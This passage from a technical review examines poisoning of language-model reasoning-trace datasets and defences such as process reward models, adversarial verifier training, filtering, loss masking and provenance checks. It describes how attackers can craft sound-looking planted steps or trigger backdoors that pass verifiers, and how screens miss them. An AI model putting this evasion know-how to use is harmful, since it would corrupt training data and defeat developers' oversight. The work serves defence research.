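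The attacks' failure to transfer from one Nemotron model to the other is weak evidence for keeping a verifier secret, because the attack was designed to find answers on which two reward models disagree. For the Skywork and 340-billion-parameter targets, the second model was Llama-Nemotron 70B, so the attacker earned more reward the lower that model scored the answer. Attacks on the 340-billion-parameter model were therefore very unlikely to transfer to it. An attacker who wanted poisons to pass an unknown verifier would keep only drafts that several verifiers score highly.

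Attacks like gibberish or missing punctuation exploit quirks of a single model, but a planted recommendation relies on verifiers looking for mistakes, which most of them probably do. Keeping the verifier secret should therefore help more against text tuned to one PRM's scores, such as the token strings and reinforcement-learning outputs described earlier, than against a fluent, sound planted step. This is an inference, since nobody has tested whether poisoned traces that pass one step verifier also pass others.

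### Training the verifier against an attacker

Defenders can also train a verifier on attacks. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their bad answers to the training data, each paired with a better one, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, though a different one might still succeed. The process took about three times the computation of ordinary training, and adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the bad answers were too alike. They also point out that the method can't find bad answers that every reward model scores highly, because it depends on disagreement between models.

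*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies the idea to individual steps. Its method, APRM, trains two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, a generator and a PRM, against each other. The generator takes a correct step from a solution in the MATH dataset and rewrites it so that it is wrong but looks right. The PRM then judges whether the step is correct. An automatic check, which the paper calls an oracle, determines whether the step is correct by comparing it with the original, mainly by testing whether the algebra and numbers still agree.

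| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | 0 | +1 |
| Right | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Right | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

The generator therefore loses a point whenever it produces a correct step, regardless of the PRM's output. Training alternates between the two models, updating each five times while the other stays fixed. Half of the PRM's examples are original correct steps, and half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect old kinds of error.

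One example shows how the generator's errors got subtler during training. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After the first roll, all odd numbers double if the roll was odd, and all even numbers halve if it was even. The problem asks for the chance of rolling a 2 next. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly calculated the chance as 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, then took their plain average, 1/4. Every calculation was correct, but the method was wrong because an even first roll is twice as likely as an odd one. The right answer is 2/9.

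Juneja and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that the contest settles down. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. They prove that one exists by a standard theorem, using the fact that the generator can write only finitely many steps of limited length. To argue that training approaches it, they subtract a penalty from each player's payoff *U* when its strategy *π* moves away from its starting point *π_0*, and add a bonus for staying varied:

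U′ = U − τ · KL(π ‖ π_0) + c_H · H(π).

KL measures the distance between the two strategies, and *H* is entropy, which measures how varied a strategy is. These terms make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own strategy, so each player has a single best reply to any fixed opponent. Juneja and colleagues conclude that an update rule that also uses the previous gradient will converge quickly to a unique equilibrium.

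That last step doesn't follow from the added terms alone. The convergence theorem applies only if those terms outweigh the players' effects on each other's gradients, which don't cancel in a game that isn't zero-sum. This seems unlikely with weights of 0.01 and rewards of 1. The theorem also concerns strategies, while training changes a neural network's weights, and Juneja and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not claim to have found the equilibrium. In their tests, the added entropy and the special update rule each improved accuracy by several points, so both seem useful even if the theorem doesn't apply.

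Even a true equilibrium would give a developer screening a dataset little assurance. It means the PRM is doing as well as it can against this generator, but the PRM could still accept many wrong steps. Juneja and colleagues don't appear to report how often the finished PRM accepts the generator's steps.

### Gains on new problems and new errors

Juneja and colleagues mostly measured how much the PRM helped other models solve problems. At each step, the solver wrote up to five candidates and the PRM guided the choice. The table gives the accuracy difference in percentage points from ReST-MCTS, which they call the strongest earlier PRM method.

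| Solver | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | −0.2 | +1.2 | +5.1 | +3.5 | +3.3 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.0 | +4.7 | +5.7 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.8 | +4.1 | +6.4 | +1.3 | −0.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.4 | +2.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +1.4 |

The gains are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points, and 5.3 on JEEBench, a set of problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. A plain average of the table gives 2.3 points overall and 3.1 on JEEBench. The 5.3 figure may belong to OlympiadBench, where the average is 5.2. There was no gain on MATH-500, which comes from the same source as the training data. The gains came on less familiar problems, as we would expect if the PRM had learned something general.

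On SciBench, a set of university science problems, APRM beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points. But the smallest solver scored 47.6% with a prompting method that explores several lines of reasoning without any PRM, and 43.2% with APRM.

The ICML 2026 listing of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* presents these results as evidence that the PRM generalises to new kinds of errors. But new problems don't necessarily bring new kinds of errors, and a solver can improve for other reasons. In a more direct test on part of PRM800K, Juneja and colleagues found that APRM agreed with the human labels better than the other PRMs did. It also repeatedly missed some errors, such as applying a theorem where its conditions don't hold. In one case, it accepted a solver's use of a test for alternating series on a series whose terms don't alternate. The generator apparently had trouble producing such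 errors, so the PRM was trained on few of them.

Guo and colleagues tested unseen attacks more directly and found transfer between attack families. They trained verifiers only on clean traces and one family, in which a hidden condition switches the model to a different line of reasoning. They then tested them on two other families: traces with an unauthorised rule or premise, and traces that justify an answer chosen in advance. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen verifier scored 93.1 and 93.9 under the strict measure, within 1.3 points of a version trained on all three.

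Transfer between subjects was much worse. When the same model trained only on common-sense questions, its strict score on symbolic puzzles was 48.4 points lower than after training on all subjects. The verifiers also scored lower on traces from a language model that had written none of their training data, though training on traces from two different models reduced the drop. An attacker who can choose which samples to alter could therefore pick the subject or language model least represented in the verifier's training data.

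### Sound steps and the generator's reward

APRM's generator is rewarded only for false steps, so training gives it no incentive to plant content in correct ones. The oracle's algebraic and numerical comparisons would find no difference between the original step in the pens problem and the planted version, "17 × 6 = 102, the kind of sum the Tally app is handy for", so the oracle should count the planted step as correct. The generator would lose a point for writing it, and the PRM would gain a point for accepting it. If such steps came up during training, the PRM would learn to accept them.

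The oracle is also limited to small edits. A rewritten step must be between half and twice the length of the original and stay close to it in wording and meaning. These limits suit false sums, but they exclude changes such as merging a paragraph on online privacy into a chemistry trace.

A developer could keep the contest but reward the generator for slipping in a recommendation that the PRM accepts, and reward the PRM for rejecting content that the solution doesn't need. Software can check whether 17 × 6 is 102, but no comparable calculation shows whether a remark belongs in a solution, so the developer would need people or a language model to judge that. The developer would also have to teach the PRM to tolerate the second checks and abandoned attempts that good traces contain. If the judge were a public language model, an attacker could test poisons against it too.

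## Whether a weak screen is still worth running

The benefit of a screen that catches half of the poison depends on how much poison the attack needs. Neither Foerster and colleagues nor Chaudhari and colleagues trained a model on a screened dataset, so the best estimate of a screen's effect on their attacks comes from the experiments in which they varied the amount of poison.

### How much poison each attack needs

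Foerster and colleagues trained their model on seven datasets. Each contained the 1,000 clean s1K samples and a different number of diverted traces for each of the three links between number problems.

| Poisoned samples per link | Share of the dataset | Test traces diverted | Answers to the wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% |
| 30 | 8.3% | 23.75% | 5.5% |
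| 40 | 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.5% |
| 50 | 13.0% | 58% | 11.75% |
| 60 | 15.3% | 57.5% | 13% |
| 70 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14% |

This attack needs many poisoned samples, so removing only some of them helps. If an attacker publishes the largest set, removing 71% of the poisoned samples would leave 20 per link, at which 10% of traces divert. Removing 86% would leave ten per link, at which none do. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 98.6% of the poisoned samples, so screening with it would have left about one per link and probably stopped the attack, but it would also have discarded 44% of the clean traces.

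Thought-Transfer needs much less poison. In tests by Chaudhari and colleagues, success rose from 0% on clean data to 79% with ten poisoned traces in 1,000, and to just over 80% with twenty, so nearly all of the rise came from the first ten traces. At its looser threshold, Gemini would remove about two of ten merged traces. If success fell in proportion, the model would still recommend the invented textbook on about 65% of questions. If an attacker planted twenty traces, a screen would have to remove half of them to bring success back down to 79%.

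### Whether the number or the share matters

The calculation for the diversions counts only the poisoned samples that remain and ignores the clean ones that the screen discards. This is safe only if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples and not on their share of the dataset. Findings from 2025 and 2026 conflict on whether it does.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that teach a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as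 much clean text as the smallest. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and raising the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000 made little difference.

Draganov and colleagues found the opposite for their hidden-sentiment attack, whose success depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. The two results most likely differ because a trigger phrase appears only in poisoned samples, so clean data don't teach the model a competing response. A hidden sentiment has no trigger, so every clean answer pulls the model's general behaviour back towards normal.

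On this reasoning, Thought-Transfer should behave more like a trigger, because its target topic appears nowhere else in the dataset. The existing results can't confirm this. The textbook and look-alike library attacks each poisoned 1% of their datasets, which were very different in size, but the attacks also had different goals. Foerster and colleagues always used the same 1,000 clean samples, so the number and share of poisoned samples rose together in their tests.

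A screen's value depends on whether the diversion rate is determined by the number of poisoned samples or by their share of the dataset. Suppose a screen flags 63.8% of poisoned and 43.9% of clean samples in the largest set of number problems, as DeepSeek-R1 did on the interval problems. It leaves 76 of the 210 poisoned samples, or about 25 per link. If the number of poisoned samples determines the rate, the table implies that between 10% and 24% of test traces will divert. But the screen also cuts the clean samples to 561, so poison still makes up 11.9% of the dataset. If the share determines the rate, between 31% and 58% will divert, and the false alarms will have cancelled much of the benefit.

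If ten altered traces are enough to poison a dataset of any size, an attacker would need only ten among the 1.2 million examples of the third OpenThoughts release. Gemini's looser threshold would remove two of those ten, along with about 168,000 clean examples.

### What happened when researchers filtered and retrained

Studies of other kinds of data have trained models on the data left after screening. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) screened fine-tuning data with a guardrail, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. The researchers removed the samples labelled unsafe, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the rest, and measured how safely it responded to harmful requests.

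| Guardrail | Harmful samples missed | Safety score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 3% | 79.23% |
| Llama Guard | 18% | 56.35% |
| Granite Guardian, with a misleading ending added to each harmful sample | 34% | 14.81% |

A screen that caught two-thirds of the harmful samples left the model with a very low safety score. The last row also uses an adaptive poison, with an ending that the researchers wrote to fool that guardrail, and the ending itself may have affected training. These three results come from one small model and openly harmful text, so they don't establish how safety varies with the miss rate for reasoning traces. They do suggest that safety can fall much faster than the miss rate rises.

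Draganov and colleagues retrained the model after applying each of their filters, and the hidden sentiment survived nearly all of them. But two of the same filters caught every poisoned sample in a published dataset from an older attack, which marks its samples with a fixed trigger word. The language-model judge had a false positive rate of 6%, and the word-frequency filter had a rate of 0%. A screen that fails against a careful attacker can therefore still stop one who reuses a known method.

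### What to do with a flagged trace

Most of the calculations so far assume that the developer deletes every flagged trace. Other ways of handling flagged traces change how much harm a false alarm does.

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | What a correct flag can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the trace | The whole trace | Nothing |
| Exclude the flagged step from training | One step | Other mentions, and later steps that use it |
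| Have a model paraphrase the trace | One generation, perhaps some quality | Planted content, since the meaning stays the same |
| Have a person read it | Reading time | Whatever the reader misses |
| Have a trusted model write a new trace | One generation | Nothing the attacker wrote in the trace |

Deleting traces from a small dataset can make the trained model worse. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared training on 1,000 traces with training on only the 421 that had correct answers. The model trained on all 1,000 scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, another competition set, while the model trained on 421 scored 43.3% and 33.3%. The AIME gap is only two problems out of 30, but the HMMT gap is large. The filter had mostly removed long, exploratory traces on hard problems, which step verifiers also tend to flag. In *EntroCoT* (2026), which aims to remove traces with right answers but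 wrong steps, fine-tuning on the remaining traces gave better accuracy than fine-tuning on the full dataset. The two results are compatible if the effect of filtering depends on which traces are removed.

The second option is called *loss masking*. The flagged text stays in the sample as context, but training skips it:

L = −Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where *m_t* is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this for samples in which a model first answers wrongly and then corrects itself. The model learns to write the critique and the revision, but not the mistake. Masking would suit a step verifier well. If a PRM wrongly flags one sound step in a hundred, deleting flagged traces throws away most of the long ones, while masking loses 1% of the steps. The developer can then afford a much stricter threshold.

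The best evidence for filtering parts of a sample instead of the whole comes from pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while still letting them learn biology. Filtering single tokens removed as much medical ability as filtering whole documents and did less damage to biology. For their largest model, removing tokens made learning medicine about 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for removing documents. Filtering still worked with inaccurate labels if the researchers lowered the classifier's threshold and used enough compute. But a classifier can recognise medical words more easily than planted reasoning steps, and nobody in that study was trying to fool it.

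Masking also demands more of the verifier, which has to find every poisoned passage in a trace, whereas deletion requires it to be right about only one step. In an example from Chaudhari and colleagues, a merged chemistry trace names the invented textbook at the start, in the middle and in its summary. Diversions have the same problem, because a verifier may flag only the sentence that links the two problems and pass the long, sound solution that follows. The developer would do better to mask everything from the first flag until the trace returns to the question.

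*Shape it Up!* offers a softer version. It runs the guardrail on the partial response after each chunk of text and gets a score *V_k* between 0 and 1 for chunk *k*, much as a PRM scores each step. The loss for a token in that chunk is

V_k · L_CE + (1 − V_k) · λ · L_KL.

The first term is the usual training loss. The second penalises the model for moving away from the original, safe model, and *λ* sets its weight. Training proceeds as normal on text that the guardrail gives a high safety score, and the model mostly stays as it was on other text. The researchers report a 20.41% improvement over the best earlier defence. A developer could replace *V_k* with a PRM's step scores, but a planted step that is sound would still score highly and be trained on as normal.

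Draganov and colleagues tested paraphrasing directly by having GPT-5.1-mini rewrite every answer in their poisoned data before training GPT-4.1 mini on it. The rate at which GPT-4.1 mini named the target fell from 66% to 32% for Catholicism, from 78% to 24% for Ronald Reagan and from 59% to 22% for Stalin, but rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom. The researchers call the reductions marginal, which seems to understate the three drops. On the larger GPT-4.1, the drops were mostly smaller. Paraphrasing should work less well on Thought-Transfer, because a faithful paraphrase keeps a product recommendation.

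Writing a new trace removes everything the attacker put into the old one. If that costs too much, a developer can discard the trace and keep the question and answer, but training on empty traces can teach a model to stop reasoning. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026), a model stopped reasoning explicitly on a chemistry task after ordinary fine-tuning on data without traces. When the researchers masked the empty section, the model still wrote valid reasoning 62% of the time. They recommend masking where a teacher model's traces are unavailable, expensive or unreliable.

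A developer with several traces for the same question can also combine them. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) keeps the steps that many traces share and drops the rare ones, on the grounds that different traces seldom contain the same mistake. This would drop a planted recommendation that is rare among traces from other sources, but it would also drop an unusual method. A developer who already has several trusted traces also has little need for the suspect one.

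### How false alarms add up across two screens

Two verifiers with different weaknesses can cover for each other. PRMs and general models do fail on different things, but a second screen also brings its own false alarms. Suppose the screens have detection rates *d_1* and *d_2* and err independently of each other. If the developer removes a trace when either one flags it, the combined detection rate is

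1 − (1 − d_1)(1 − d_2),

and the false positive rates combine in the same way. If the developer removes a trace only when both flag it, the rates multiply.

The example below applies rates measured by Sun and colleagues to a dataset of 10 poisoned and 990 clean traces. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM caught 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers and wrongly flagged 20.7% of sound solutions. Claude Fable 5 caught 83.4% and wrongly flagged at most 9.5%, so the table uses 9.5%.

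| Rule | Poisoned traces removed | Clean traces removed |
|---|---|---|
| PRM alone | 6.8 | 205 |
| Claude Fable 5 alone | 8.3 | 94 |
| Either flags | 9.5 | 279 |
| Both flag | 5.7 | 20 |

Adding the PRM to the stronger model removes about one more poisoned trace and 185 more clean ones. Requiring both flags removes by far the fewest clean traces but leaves four poisoned ones. That may be few enough to stop an attack that needs many samples, but may not be for Thought-Transfer. The two tools' errors won't be independent, since both are likely to miss the same subtle flaws and reject the same difficult solutions. The "either" rule will therefore catch fewer poisoned traces than the table shows, and the "both" rule will catch more.

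Combining two weak screens achieves almost nothing. Discarding every trace flagged by either Gemini's looser threshold or the perplexity filter would catch 30% of merged poison and remove 29% of clean traces.

### Checks that do not judge the reasoning

Tools that check for something else may be more useful partners for a step verifier. For mathematics, one candidate is a formal proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, however fluent the wording. But traces are in ordinary language, so a language model has to translate them first, and a bad translation of a sound step causes a false alarm. Translation also removes planted content such as a product recommendation, so the checker would receive only the sound mathematics around it and accept the trace. Nobody appears to have tested a proof checker on poisoned traces.

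A short script may screen for diversions just as well. If a trace claims that two problems are equivalent, the developer can solve both on a small case and compare the answers. For example, the claim that the factorial of n equals the product of the first n Fibonacci numbers fails at n = 5, where the factorial is 120 and the product is 30. The same test would expose the false links between the interval problems.

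An attacker has to repeat a product name to teach it to a model, and comparing samples with one another can reveal that repetition. The word-frequency filter that Draganov and colleagues used compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a trusted reference set. The textbook's invented title and the look-alike library's name would not appear in any reference set, so both should stand out after ten mentions. A person could read a list of such names much faster than the traces. The VPN is harder to catch because it is a real brand, though ten mentions in a set of mathematics and science problems would still look odd. These are predictions, because Chaudhari and colleagues tested only screens that score one trace at a time.

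The method fails if the poison has no repeated feature. On the hidden-sentiment data, the word-frequency filter mostly reacted to formatting. Draganov and colleagues also tried four methods that convert each sample to a list of numbers and look for clusters or outliers. After this filtering, GPT-4.1 mini still named the target in 30% to 82% of answers.

Provenance checks, which establish where data came from, may take the least work of all. A Thought-Transfer attacker starts from a sound dataset. If the original is public, a developer can find every alteration by matching the questions and comparing the traces. Harmless reformatting could cause false alarms, but normalising the files first would remove most of them. The comparison doesn't work against an attacker who publishes a new dataset, because no original exists. The developer can then only ask who made the dataset and which model wrote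 the traces.

### Defences that act on the model

Other defences change the training or repair the model afterwards. One drops samples with a high loss during training, on the theory that the model learns ordinary material sooner than poison. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried this on data that taught a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse certain requests. Dropping the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned samples, no better than chance. The researchers suspect that the model already knew how to refuse, so the poison was easy to learn. A product recommendation in fluent text is probably easy to learn too.

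*Critical-CoT*, published in April 2026, retrains a model to detect attacks while answering. Truong and Le built a dataset in which half the questions are clean and the other half contain a suspicious phrase or a corrupted worked example. Each attacked question is paired with an answer that points out the problem and then solves the question normally. They first train the model to imitate the answers in the dataset, then use direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train it to prefer the better of two answers. The worse answer either follows the attack or raises a false alarm about a clean question.

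The second stage matters because the model flags too many clean questions after the first. After imitation alone, one model flagged 13.4% of clean questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 93.9% to 76.5%. After both stages, it flagged 1.0% and scored 91.7%. A false alarm also does less harm here than in a dataset screen, because the model ignores a harmless phrase and still answers the question.

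The main results cover three models that an attacker had fine-tuned to add a wrong step after a trigger phrase. The defence cut the share of answers containing that step from between 84% and 99% to below 1% for all three. On grade-school maths, continued training on clean data left the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B at 90%, and two other defences that inspect the question or the answer left it near 64%. About 1,000 training examples were enough for the defence to work, and a model trained on arithmetic also resisted attacks on common-sense questions.

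Truong and Le say that they tested with triggers absent from the training set, but they list the same two triggers as examples when describing that set. The results may therefore overstate how well the defence handles new triggers. They also acknowledge that the defence does not recover all of the accuracy lost to an attack. On grade-school maths, the defended gpt-oss-20B answered 72.4% of triggered questions correctly, and the attacked model had already dropped to 74.4% on clean ones. The extra training also requires more compute, which could be substantial for a large model.

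The main limit of *Critical-CoT* against clean-label poison is that it looks for abnormal phrases. A question about online privacy contains none, and Truong and Le did not test attacks triggered by a topic. Their poisoned samples also had wrong answers, so they were not clean-label. Screening and *Critical-CoT* therefore cover different attacks, and neither has been shown to work well against Thought-Transfer.

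Preference training on ordinary reasoning data weakened the Thought-Transfer attack only slightly. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on 10,000 pairs of good and bad mathematical reasoning. Two rounds reduced attack success from 60% to 51%, but also reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.8% to 51.2%.

A developer can also question the finished model. Draganov and colleagues asked their models directly about favourites and used GPT-5 to judge the replies. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every test of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. The method did much worse when the sentiment appeared only after a trigger. A developer could find the textbook attack the same way, by asking the model to recommend chemistry books, but only if they thought to ask about that topic.
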